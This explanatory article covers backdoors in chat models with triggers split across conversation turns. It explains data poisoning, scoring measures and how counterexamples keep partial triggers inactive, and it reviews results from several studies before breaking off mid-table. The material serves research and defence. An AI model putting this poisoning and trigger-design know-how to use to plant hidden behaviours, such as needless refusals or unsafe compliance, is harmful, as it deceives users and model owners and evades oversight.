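# Backdoor triggers split across several turns of a conversation

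## What is a backdoor in a chat model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. In a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the trigger might be a word, a topic or a turn number. The payload might be an advertisement, a needless refusal, or an answer to a request that the model would normally turn down. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so its owner sees no sign of the backdoor in ordinary use. Because a chat model processes the whole conversation before each reply, an attacker can split the trigger across several messages so that no single message contains all of it.

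The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a backdoor as the result of a poisoning attack, which interferes with a model during training. It also gives the older word "trojan" and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave for ordinary users and arouse suspicion.

### How altered examples teach a hidden rule

A chat model starts as a base model, which a developer has trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then turns it into a chat model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes this step as training on data laid out as a sequence of messages. Each example is a conversation that includes the desired replies. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each of these replies becomes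 more probable given everything that precedes it. Afterwards the model gives the same kind of reply to questions that weren't in the examples.

Nothing in this procedure depends on who wrote an example. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as a plain sum:

total loss = loss on the clean conversations + loss on the poisoned conversations

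"Loss" here measures how badly the model predicts the example replies, and both terms use the same measure. In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered conversations into the data, and the model learns them exactly as it learns the unaltered ones.

Suppose a travel company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 example conversations, and somebody has altered 500 of them. In each altered conversation, the user mentions a lighthouse and the reply recommends one particular hotel. The other 9,500 never mention a lighthouse, and their replies are honest. A model that always or never recommended the hotel would do badly on one of the two groups. A model can fit both by recommending the hotel if the conversation mentions a lighthouse and answering normally otherwise. Training pushes the parameters towards that rule for the same reason that it pushes them towards answering French questions in French.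 In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) liken a backdoor to a shortcut or spurious correlation, which models also pick up by accident.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack, illustrates a backdoored model with two networks side by side. One does the ordinary job, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer passes on the ordinary answer unless the second network detects the trigger. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the buyer has specified the model's architecture. The detector therefore has to share parameters with the rest of the model, and the attacker can put it there by training on altered examples. A buyer who inspects the model finds no separate part to remove. Testing on held-out data does not help much either, because the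 buyer's data contain no triggers and the model performs as promised on ordinary inputs.

Most of the chat-model studies planted backdoors by altering the training data, though an attacker may also tamper with the training code.

### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that someone has altered. For the travel assistant, it is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The other two basic measures come from tests on the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of conversations with the full trigger in which the payload appears. If a tester runs 200 conversations that mention a lighthouse and the model promotes the hotel in 190 of them, the rate is 95%. The false activation rate is the share of conversations without the full trigger in which the payload appears. If the model promotes the hotel in 4 of 1,000 conversations that don't mention a lighthouse, the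 rate is 0.4%.

An attacker wants the false activation rate very near zero, and 0.4% may be too high. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce 4,000 unexplained recommendations of the same hotel, and somebody would probably notice.

Published attack success rates need careful comparison because studies count successes differently. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, mostly used a fixed sentence as the payload, so they could check for an exact match. Tong and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless requests, and counted a reply as the payload when a smaller language model scored its similarity to the planted refusal above 0.65. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, had GPT-4 judge whether replies to harmful questions were unsafe. Models can give unsafe replies even without a backdoor. When Hao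 and colleagues ran their trigger tests on models trained only on the clean data, between 3% and 18% of the conversations still counted as successes, so an attack success rate for harmful answers means little without the rate for an unaltered model.

Papers report false activations under different names. Lu and colleagues report a "clean rate", the share of non-target turns on which the model behaved normally; their average of 99.96% amounts to a false activation rate of 0.04%. Tong and colleagues report "clean accuracy" for conversations with no trigger and a separate false trigger rate for conversations with only part of it. Definitions of the poisoning rate also vary. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, count only the training examples that contain both the trigger and the malicious reply. Their training data also include matched conversations that lack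 the trigger and end in a refusal, so the attacker had to supply more material than a stated rate of 5% suggests. They also compute the attack success rate only over conversations in which the trigger appeared, which excludes failed attempts to produce it.

### Why an old message can change a new reply

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, not as the separate messages the user sees. Before each reply, software joins all the messages so far using a chat template, which adds separators and labels showing who wrote each message. Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face gives the example of two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one of which uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other uses a role label before every message. The template can also end the text with the label that opens an assistant's message, so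 that the model continues with a reply. Without that label, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

When a user asks a third question, the text the model reads contains the first two questions and their replies, followed by the third question, each with its label. If the first question mentioned a lighthouse, that word is still in the text.

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the company's Claude models is stateless by default, which means that a developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. The conversation's past is whatever text the program sends, and the developer may write the assistant's earlier messages by hand. A feature in beta lets the interface keep the conversation, so that later requests carry only the new messages.

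Hao and colleagues put this into a formula. Write x_i for the user's message in turn i, y_i for the model's reply, and θ for the parameters. Then

h_i = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, ..., x_(i−1), y_(i−1), x_i)

y_i = f(h_i | θ)

where h_i is the conversation history together with the current message, and f is the model. In turn 3 the input h_3 consists of five texts; in turn i it consists of 2i − 1, and only one of them is the message that the user has just sent. Zhang and colleagues use a version closer to how models run in practice. They treat the reply as a random draw, with probabilities that depend on the history, the current message and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places at the start. On that view the history sets the odds of each possible reply, and a backdoor brings the odds of the payload close to certainty once the trigger is present.

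The backdoor itself fits the same notation. Let g(h_i) equal 1 if the trigger is present in h_i and 0 if it is not, and let θ* be the parameters after tampering. Adapting the definition that Lu and colleagues give, the attacker wants

f(h_i | θ*) ≈ the payload, if g(h_i) = 1

f(h_i | θ*) ≈ f(h_i | θ), the normal reply, if g(h_i) = 0

The function g takes all of h_i as input. Its output may depend only on the newest message, as in the older attacks on single prompts, or on a message from ten turns ago, or on several messages at once.

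### How a backdoor differs from a multi-turn jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to get round a model's restrictions by prompting it. Jailbreaks can also work through the conversation history, and from the outside they may look much like backdoors. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn jailbreak, in which the attacker opens with innocuous requests and gradually escalates. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes it as an attack in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content comes only after the conversation has built up enough shared context.

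In terms of the formula, a jailbreaker takes θ as given and searches for an h_i that makes the model misbehave. A backdoor attacker changes θ beforehand so that the model misbehaves on an h_i the attacker has chosen. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored models, likewise distinguishes jailbreaks, which leave the parameters unaltered, from backdoors, whose malicious behaviour is stored in the parameters and persists from one conversation to the next.

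A backdoor's trigger therefore doesn't have to persuade the model. For example, mentioning a lighthouse gives it no reason to recommend a hotel. If both conversations were replayed on an untampered copy of the model, the Crescendo dialogue should work about as well as before, because it exploits a weakness in the ordinary model, while the lighthouse dialogue would produce ordinary travel advice. The two kinds of attack also require effort at different times. PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps refining a prompt against another, needs about twenty queries to succeed. Someone who knows a working trigger can skip that search, but somebody must first have tampered with the model's training.

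The payload can be something a jailbreaker would not want. Tong and colleagues made their models refuse harmless requests, and Lu and colleagues consider unsolicited advertisements and deliberately poorer answers, all of which hurt the person using the model. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, as in the experiments of Hao and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, the reply may be indistinguishable from one produced by a jailbreak, differing only in how the model came to give it.

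### From stop signs to chatbots

Backdoor attacks were developed for image classifiers before chat models. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. NIST counts this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Text was harder to attack because words are discrete and a hidden trigger has to preserve the sentence's meaning, but researchers later built triggers from characters, words and whole sentences for sentiment analysis and machine translation. Triggers for large language models followed, consisting of a topic, a year stated in the prompt, or several keys placed in different parts of one prompt (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *LoRAScan*). These attacks still treated the prompt as a single input. In April 2024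 Hao and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic analysis of backdoors in chat models, using pairs of topics that come up in different turns. At about the same time, Tong and colleagues did something similar with rare words, names and computer-optimised strings. In July 2024, at the security conference ASIA CCS, Chen and colleagues presented an attack that places a trigger in each user message of a dialogue. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it had a success rate of at least 96% on four chatbot models.

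## How can a trigger be split across several turns?

A split trigger consists of several cues combined by a logical AND. Each part is a simple condition, such as the presence of a word or a topic, and the backdoor should work only if the conversation history meets every one of them. If the parts are c_1 to c_k, the function g, which marks whether the trigger is present in the history h_i, becomes a product:

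g(h_i) = [c_1 is in h_i] × [c_2 is in h_i] × ... × [c_k is in h_i]

Each bracket equals 1 if its part is present and 0 if not, so one missing part makes the whole product 0. The parts can be of different kinds. Lu and colleagues mainly use a turn number as the trigger, but they also define a variant that adds a condition on the content of the user's newest message.

Taken literally, the rule, once met, stays true for the rest of the conversation unless software cuts old messages. Hao and colleagues use a narrower version, in which the last part of the trigger must be in the newest message. The payload comes in the reply to that message, and all earlier replies must be normal.

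### Two names and a refusal

One trigger that Tong and colleagues tested consists of two arbitrarily chosen names, John and Jeff, each followed by a colon at the start of a user message. Dialogues scraped from forums often have speakers' names in front of the messages, so the altered examples look like ordinary transcripts. The payload is a needless refusal: "As a helpful assistant chatbot, I am unable to answer that question".

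Suppose a user asks how to start learning Spanish, gets an answer, and then asks what to do next. Neither question gives a model any reason to refuse. The four cases differ in which names are present. The last column gives the share of test conversations in which Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, produced the refusal after training at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Before the first message | Before the second message | Intended reply to the second message | Refusals measured |
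|---|---|---|---|
| no name | no name | normal advice | 0.04% |
| John | no name | normal advice | 10.99% |
| no name | Jeff | normal advice | 0.78% |
| John | Jeff | refusal | 97.58% |

Even when the user supplies both names, the model should answer the first question properly, because at that point the history contains only John. It refuses one turn later, in reply to a message that contains only Jeff. That message contains just a name and a harmless question, so someone who reads it by itself can't tell the fourth case from the third.

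The model followed the AND rule closely but not exactly. It refused 11% of the time when only John appeared, far more than the 0.04% in conversations without names.

### The comparison with secret sharing

Tong and colleagues took the idea from cryptography. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) describes eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead divides a secret number into n pieces, so that any k of them are enough to recover it while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. He calls this a (k, n) threshold scheme.

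The scheme works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret is the polynomial's constant term, which is its value at 0, and the pieces are its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other coefficients are random, and the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime number.

With k = 2, the prime 11, the secret 7 and a randomly chosen slope of 3, the line is 7 + 3x. Its value at 1 is 10, and its value at 2 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, so the two pieces are 10 and 2. Someone with both pieces can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11, and subtract it from 10 to get the secret, 7. Someone with only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope (0 fits a slope of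 10, 1 fits a slope of 9, and so on) and every slope was equally likely.

Tong and colleagues compare the payload to a secret and the cues to pieces of that secret. The payload appears when all the cues are in the conversation history, and it should not appear if one is missing.

The analogy describes what the attacker wants, but training does not guarantee it. Shamir's proof covers every case, but a model learns its rule from examples and gets some cases wrong. Tong and colleagues write that partial triggers set off Mistral-7B less than 10% of the time in all cases, though their own results include a rate of 10.99%. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was much less reliable. With computer-optimised strings as the cues and a 5% poisoning rate, the first string alone produced the refusal in 44% of conversations, compared with 0.04% when neither string was present. With rare words at the same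 poisoning rate, either word alone led to refusals in about 38% of conversations, but the model also refused in 36% of conversations with no trigger at all, so it had mostly learned to refuse too often.

The two schemes also differ in where the secret is. In Shamir's scheme, the pieces jointly contain it. He describes a company whose cheque-signing device needs the cards of any three executives, and he points out that the device itself holds no secret information, so nobody has to protect it from inspection. In a backdoored model, the refusal is in the parameters, and the names John and Jeff contain none of it. Someone who can inspect the parameters therefore has something to find, even without knowing any part of the trigger.

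A partial trigger may also leave traces inside the model when the reply looks normal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that required the user to claim to work for the federal government and ask for a policy position in the same prompt. They trained a reference model to reproduce the backdoored model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on harmless prompts. Then they measured how much the two models differed on other prompts. By one of their two measures, prompts with the full trigger were about 7 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and near misses were still 3.7 above it. With Shamir's scheme, an incomplete set of pieces would produce a difference of exactly zero. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test conversations, so it is unknown how large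 the effect would be if the parts were in separate turns.

Finally, a threshold scheme allows for spare pieces, so any six of the eleven scientists are enough. The split triggers that Tong and colleagues and Hao and colleagues tested have two parts and need both, so they match only the special case k = n = 2.

### How many split triggers are possible?

Hao and colleagues explain the attacker's extra freedom by describing the set of all possible inputs. Write D_x1 for the set of messages a user might send in turn 1, D_y1 for the set of replies the model might give, and so on. The possible inputs in turn i are then

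D_h_i = D_x1 × D_y1 × D_x2 × D_y2 × ... × D_xi

The × here is the Cartesian product, which contains every combination of one item from each set. If a user could choose from only 100 messages in each turn, there would be 100³, or a million, possible sequences of three user messages. An attacker who targets a single prompt can use only one of these sets. In a conversation, the attacker can choose any combination of turns and place a cue in each.

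For simplicity, Hao and colleagues leave out the model's replies, assuming that an attacker cannot directly control them. Zhang and colleagues later built an attack that does use the replies, by asking a harmless question that gets the model to produce the cue itself.

To count the triggers, suppose the attacker has V candidate cues and wants a trigger with k parts. There are V choices for each part, which gives V^k ordered selections. In a conversation with n user messages, there are C(n, k) ways to choose the k messages that will contain the parts, where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!). The total is

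V^k × C(n, k)

With 10,000 candidate words, a one-word trigger has 10,000 possible values if its position doesn't matter. A two-word trigger has 10,000² = 100 million ordered pairs, and each pair can be split across two of ten user messages in C(10, 2) = 45 ways, which gives 4.5 billion combinations. A third word raises the total to 120 trillion. If the payload has to come in reply to the tenth message, as in the version of Hao and colleagues, the last trigger word must be in that message, so a two-word trigger has only 9 possible placements.

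These figures count the designs an attacker could choose from. They can greatly overstate how much work it takes to find the trigger, because a trained model may respond to some of those designs in the same way. If a pair of words works in either order, there are about 50 million pairs to try instead of 100 million, and if the distance between the words makes no difference, testing one of the 45 placements can be enough. Topics are even easier to hit by accident, since thousands of different sentences count as a question about banking. The formula also assumes that the attacker can make a model respond to any combination it counts, which becomes harder as the number of parts grows.

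An attacker could instead put all the parts in one message. Hao and colleagues tried this with models that answer single instructions, joining a harmless question about banking to a harmful question, and the attack still succeeded in about 80% of tests. But the combined message looked odd. Its average similarity to the harmful question alone was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When the two questions are in separate turns, neither has to be altered, so the similarity is 1. The main advantage of splitting the trigger is therefore that each message looks natural.

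### The forerunner: keys in different parts of one prompt

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) placed the parts of a trigger, which they call keys, in different components of a single prompt. Their prompts have an instruction field for the task and an input field for the text to work on. In one experiment, the task was to name the emotion expressed in a message. The keys were "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the input, and the payload was the answer "joy", whatever the message expressed. In another, the model answered questions about pictures, and the keys were the word "perhaps" in the question and a red patch in the middle of the picture.

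When 3% of the training data contained both keys and the false answer, LLaMA-7B output "joy" in every test that had both keys in their proper places. When keys were missing or misplaced, it wrongly output "joy" in at most 2.06% of cases. An unaltered model made the same mistake in 2% to 3% of cases, so the backdoor added no visible errors. The attack needed more altered examples to work reliably on larger models in the same family, about 5% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

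Huang and colleagues also measured how conspicuous the keys were, using perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. On a task about hateful tweets, one key raised the perplexity of the instruction by 374, and two keys raised it by 783, so splitting the keys roughly halved the increase in the instruction. Splitting gave no advantage when they measured the whole prompt, where perplexity rose by 27 with the keys in separate fields and by about 25 with both in one. Splitting therefore helps hide the keys from a check that examines each field separately, and the same reasoning applies to a check that examines each message separately.

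In a conversation, a chat model has to answer after the first part of the trigger, before the second has arrived, and the attacker needs that answer to be normal. The composite attack did not have this constraint, because Huang's models read both keys at once and answered once.

### Why the training data contain partial triggers

Suppose an attacker takes a set of ordinary conversations without names and adds only conversations that contain both names and a refusal. A model can fit these data by learning to refuse either when both names are present or whenever Jeff appears. Both rules give the same loss, so nothing in the training favours the one the attacker wants.

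The altered conversations provide some evidence against a rule based on John alone, because the reply to the first message, which comes after John, is normal. Hao and colleagues note that the safe reply to the first topic does the same in their data. The altered conversations contain no such evidence against a rule based only on the second part, Jeff, so the attacker adds conversations with only one part, followed by normal replies. Training on these discourages the simpler rules. For example, a model that refuses at every mention of Jeff does badly on the examples in which Jeff appears alone and the assistant answers properly.

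Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the emotion task without such examples, using only clean prompts and prompts containing both keys, at four poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. The key in the input field alone then produced the false answer in 86% to nearly 100% of tests, while the key in the instruction field alone did so in less than 2%. The model had learned an ordinary one-word trigger and ignored the other word. An attacker who measured only the attack success rate might not have noticed, because prompts with both keys worked in at least 90% of tests.

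When Huang and colleagues added examples with a single key and the correct answer, the false activation rate for either key alone fell below 3% at the highest poisoning rate. However, the model gave the false answer in 44% of cases when both keys were in the instruction field, and in 23% when both were in the input field. It had learned that both words were necessary but had not fully learned where they belonged. The researchers wanted each key to work only in its own field, so they added correctly answered examples with the keys in the wrong places. In a conversation, an attacker may not mind if the parts work in several positions, since this makes the backdoor easier to set off.

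The number of these counterexamples also matters. In a test with GPT-J-6B, halving their number relative to the fully triggered examples let the instruction key alone produce the payload in 35% of cases. Adding more counterexamples lowered false activations but sometimes slightly reduced attack success. Tong and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their results, where a higher poisoning rate, which also meant more partial triggers, sometimes made the full trigger less effective.

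Even equal numbers of examples may not be enough if one cue is much easier to detect than the other. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger combines a rare word at the start of the input with a minimum length. The training data included 300 short texts with the word, 300 long texts without it, and 300 long texts with it. Only the last group had the payload. The model still began to produce the payload when the word appeared in texts that were too short. It relied too heavily on the word, which is a clearer signal than length because it is either present or absent, while length changes gradually. Adding counterexamples close to the minimum length largely corrected this. Many split triggers could have the same weakness, such as those that pair an unusual word with a common topic, though neither Tong and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues tested such a mixture.

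Zhang and colleagues isolated the cue most completely. In their matched conversations, the user's messages are the same with and without the trigger, so the two versions differ only in the model's own earlier reply.

The need for counterexamples also limits how many parts a trigger can practically have. A trigger with n parts has 2^n − 2 partial triggers, which are all its subsets except the empty one and the full trigger. Two parts give 2 partial triggers, three give 6, five give 30 and ten give 1,022. An attacker may not need counterexamples for every partial trigger, since a model can generalise from some to others, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a prompt into too many components makes it difficult to prevent all false activations.

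### What happens when the parts move

During training, Tong and colleagues always put the two parts of the trigger in the first two user messages. To find out what Mistral-7B had learned from this, they then swapped the parts, moved the second part to the third message so that an ordinary turn came between them, or used the first part twice without the second. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of refusals at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The last column comes from their separate test of partial triggers and is for comparison.

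| Trigger | Parts swapped | A turn between them | First part twice | First part once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 70 / 85 / 83 | 68 / 65 / 67 | 19 / 21 / 74 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| Names | 98 / 97 / 86 | 54 / 60 / 51 | 0.17 / 0.26 / 0.09 | 11 / 2 / 10 |
| Optimised strings | 94 / 100 / 79 | 76 / 12 / 30 | 76 / 74 / 6 | 0 / 1 / 1 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the combination regardless of position. The results mostly support this. Swapping the parts changed the refusal rate by at most about one percentage point for names and optimised strings, but lowered it by 11 to 29 points for rare words. Hao and colleagues count every change of order as a new form of the trigger, but for the names, John before Jeff and Jeff before John were in effect the same trigger.

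The distance between the parts mattered much more. A single ordinary turn between them reduced the refusal rate for every kind of trigger, in the worst case from nearly 100% to 12%. Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model beginning to forget earlier context. That seems doubtful, because the model reads the whole three-turn conversation before it replies. In the training data, the parts were always in neighbouring messages and the refusal always came in the second reply, so the model may simply have learned these patterns as part of the trigger. Hao and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses the turns for the earlier parts at random, which should discourage a model from learning a fixed distance.

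The repeated cue is the most informative test, because under a true AND rule two copies of one part should have no more effect than one. With rare words, a second copy raised the refusal rate from 1–5% to 19–74%. These models had partly learned to count rare words instead of detecting whether both parts were present. Two of the three models with optimised strings showed the same error. A defender who has found only one part might therefore be able to set off the backdoor by repeating it.

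With names, by contrast, using John twice produced a refusal in less than 0.3% of conversations, even lower than the rate for using John once. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned the words themselves, but the result also fits a broader rule that the model refuses when two messages contain two different names. That rule would explain why the order of John and Jeff made no difference and why a second John had no effect. None of the three tests pairs John with a third name, such as Mary, and the partial triggers in the training data contain only one name each, so the model could not have learned from them to tell Jeff from Mary. If the model learned the broader rule, any pasted forum thread with two named speakers could set off the refusal.

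## How well did split triggers work in experiments?

In each of the three 2024 studies that first split a trigger across several turns, at least one model produced the payload in more than 90% of tests with the full trigger. The models differed much more in how they responded to partial triggers. Mistral-7B rarely produced the payload in response to them, while one version of Llama-3-8B produced it in 60% of conversations that contained only one of the two parts.

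The studies used different models, cues and payloads, so their percentages don't all measure the same thing.

| Study | Models | Trigger | Payload | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DialoGPT and three others, with 125 to 350 million parameters | the same short word or punctuation mark in every user message | a spam link | 2% in the main tests |
| Hao and colleagues | TinyLlama-Chat (1.1 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion) | two topics in different turns | an unsafe answer to a harmful question | about 8% |
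| Tong and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | two rare words, names or optimised strings in different user messages | refusal of a harmless question | 5%, 10% and 20% |

Hao and colleagues do not state a poisoning rate, but they altered 2,000 of about 24,000 conversations, or roughly 8%. The number of poisoned conversations varies even more than the rate. Chen and colleagues used 13,118 everyday English dialogues, so 2% is about 260 conversations. Tong and colleagues used half of a collection of 200,000, so their lowest rate, 5%, is about 5,000.

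### Results with the full trigger

Chen and colleagues compared placing a cue in one message of the conversation with placing it in every user message. They tested six interjections, such as "aha", and six punctuation marks, such as "?!", on 1,000 conversations each. Placing the cue in every user message raised the average attack success rate from 97.4% to 99.5% for interjections and from 83.0% to 99.0% for punctuation. The largest gain was for "!?", from 57.5% to 99.8%.

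Repeating the cue also reduced the number of altered conversations the attack needed. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it nearly doubled the average success rate. At 0.5%, even the repeated cue worked only 25% of the time. With a semicolon as the cue and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack reached a 96% success rate on the three other small models, which were versions of GPT-Neo, OPT and LLaMA.

Chen and colleagues explain the improvement by the richer context, which lets the model associate the payload with several cues instead of one. There is a simpler possible explanation. They counted a conversation as a success if the link appeared in any of the model's replies, and a cue in every message gives the model several occasions to produce it. Suppose that a single "!?" works 57.5% of the time and that a conversation offers five independent chances. The probability that at least one succeeds is then

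1 − (1 − 0.575)^5 ≈ 98.6%

which is close to the 99.8% that they measured. The calculation is rough, because replies in the same conversation aren't independent and the two models had different training data. But it does mean that a high success rate with repeated cues is no evidence that the model combined them.

Hao and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the model had to give a normal reply to the first topic and an unsafe answer to the second. In one version of the attack, both topics were harmful (drugs and robbery), and in the other, a harmless topic (banking) came before a harmful one. The table gives the share of 100 test conversations that met both conditions, for backdoored models and for models trained only on the clean data.

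| Model | Two harmful topics: clean model | Two harmful topics: backdoored model | Harmless, then harmful: clean model | Harmless, then harmful: backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | 18% | 76% | 8% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 94% | 3% | 93% |

Comparison with the clean models shows that the order of topics alone does not explain the unsafe answers. On Vicuna, the backdoor raised the rate of unsafe answers by 82 percentage points in the first version and 90 in the second. It barely lowered the quality of replies to harmless questions, which GPT-4 rated at 8.96 out of 10 without the backdoor and at 8.68 and 8.89 with the two backdoored versions.

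Splitting the trigger also seems to have weakened the attack little, if at all. When Hao and colleagues trained TinyLlama to respond to a single harmful topic, the attack succeeded in 78% of tests, compared with 76% for two harmful topics and 86% for a harmless topic followed by a harmful one.

Tong and colleagues trained nine backdoored versions of each of their two models, one for every combination of trigger type and poisoning rate. The full trigger worked in 94% of tests on average for Mistral-7B and 80% for Llama-3-8B. They write in their abstract that adding one token to each of two messages, in 5% of the data, can bring the success rate above 99%. This is true of Mistral-7B with rare words as triggers, but the same attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 75% of the time.

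### Did the models wait for all the parts?

Only two of the three studies, Hao et al. and Tong et al., tested whether the backdoor stays inactive until the last part of the trigger arrives.

Chen and colleagues included no counterexamples with only some of the cues in their training data, although the replies in the middle of their altered dialogues were normal. Their tests also did not check whether the model waited for all the cues, so a model that produced the spam link after the first "aha" would have scored as well as one that waited until the end. In one experiment they put the cue in only the last few messages of the test conversation and still counted the link as a success. Their trigger is therefore better described as a repeated cue than as a strict AND of several parts.

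Chen and colleagues recognised false activation as a problem. An earlier attack by other researchers, which used a full stop as its trigger, often set off the payload without the trigger once the chatbot had a system prompt. However, Chen and colleagues give no false activation rate for their own models. They report perplexity, which averaged 4.06 for interjections and 4.08 for punctuation, against 4.07 for a model trained on clean data, so the models still produced ordinary dialogue about as well as before. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, and would barely change if a model inserted a spam link into one ordinary conversation in a hundred.

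Hao and colleagues tested their models on conversations with only one of the harmful topics. Vicuna gave unsafe answers in 4% of these conversations after either version of the attack, slightly below the clean model's 6%. TinyLlama was less selective. It gave unsafe answers in 8% after training on two harmful topics and 12% after training on the mixed pair, compared with 5% for its clean version.

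Those results rule out a backdoor that responds to any question about robbery, but they don't show whether the first topic has to be banking. Hao and colleagues describe no test in which a harmless conversation about something else, such as cooking, came before the robbery question. A model might have learned to answer that question after any harmless opening. Many more ordinary conversations would then activate the backdoor than the attacker intended.

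Tong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on partial triggers. Each cell below gives the percentage of conversations in which the model refused, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Model and trigger | Both parts | First part only | Second part only | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare words | 99 / 96 / 99 | 3 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B, names | 98 / 96 / 85 | 11 / 2 / 10 | 1 / 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
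| Mistral-7B, optimised strings | 94 / 100 / 79 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, rare words | 75 / 89 / 100 | 38 / 31 / 17 | 38 / 60 / 8 | 36 / 14 / 4 |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 63 / 72 / 90 | 12 / 29 / 42 | 37 / 14 / 9 | 8 / 7 / 7 |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised strings | 65 / 85 / 83 | 44 / 0 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 2 |

When only one part of the trigger was present, Mistral-7B refused 2.7% of the time on average and Llama-3-8B 23%. The worst case was Llama-3-8B trained with rare words at a 10% poisoning rate, which refused in 59.83% of conversations with only the second word and 89% of those with both. An attacker would gain little secrecy from such a trigger, since anyone who happened to use the second word would probably get a refusal.

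Some of the Llama-3-8B models also refused when there was no trigger. Tong and colleagues write that clean accuracy was nearly 100% except for Llama-3-8B with rare words as triggers, where the lowest figure was 64.47%. But with names as triggers, the same model also refused between 7% and 8% of ordinary questions. Users of a deployed assistant would probably report that fault within a day.

More poisoned data did not reliably make Llama-3-8B more selective. With rare words, it eventually helped. At a 20% poisoning rate, the full trigger worked almost every time, and refusals without any trigger fell to 4%. With names, the full trigger's success rate rose from 63% to 90% as the poisoning rate increased, but the first name alone also became more effective, going from 12% to 42%. The reported percentages move in steps of about 0.09 points, which implies more than 1,100 conversations per test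 and a margin of error of at most about three points. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test conversations, so they must come mainly from training. Tong and colleagues report one result per setting and no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern would return if they trained the models again.

### How much depends on the scoring

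Chen and colleagues had the simplest payload to score, because a reply either contains the spam link or doesn't. The difficulty was that their rule allowed any reply in the conversation to count.

Tong and colleagues scored replies by their similarity to the planted refusal. They set the threshold at 0.65 so that a reworded refusal would count and an arbitrary answer would not, and they acknowledge that the method could be more robust. It may miss a refusal with a long explanation attached, or count an honest statement that the model doesn't know something as a refusal. They report no comparison with human judgements.

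Still, Llama-3-8B's 36% for rare words probably reflects real refusals rather than a faulty threshold. By the same measure, the version with optimised strings at a 5% poisoning rate scored only 0.04% on conversations without a trigger. That figure would have been much higher if the measure often mistook normal answers for refusals.

Unsafe answers are harder to score because they have no fixed wording. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4 to count a reply as safe if it did not answer the harmful question directly or if it warned about legal or ethical risks. A reply that gives full instructions and ends with a warning could therefore pass as safe, which would make the attack look weaker than it was. A direct but useless answer counts as unsafe, which makes the attack look stronger. The score measures whether the model was willing to answer, but it is a poor measure of how much the answer would help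 someone do harm.

Their test sets were also small. With 100 conversations, a measured rate of 94% is compatible with a true rate of about 87% to 97%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the comparison with a clean model at 12%, but it matters for smaller differences, such as those between models of different sizes.

### A rerun on five other models

A later study of backdoor removal provides a check by a separate group. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, reran the attack of Hao and colleagues on five models before trying to repair them. (The first author is a different Chen from the one who led the DialoGPT study.) These are the attack success rates before any repair:

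| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
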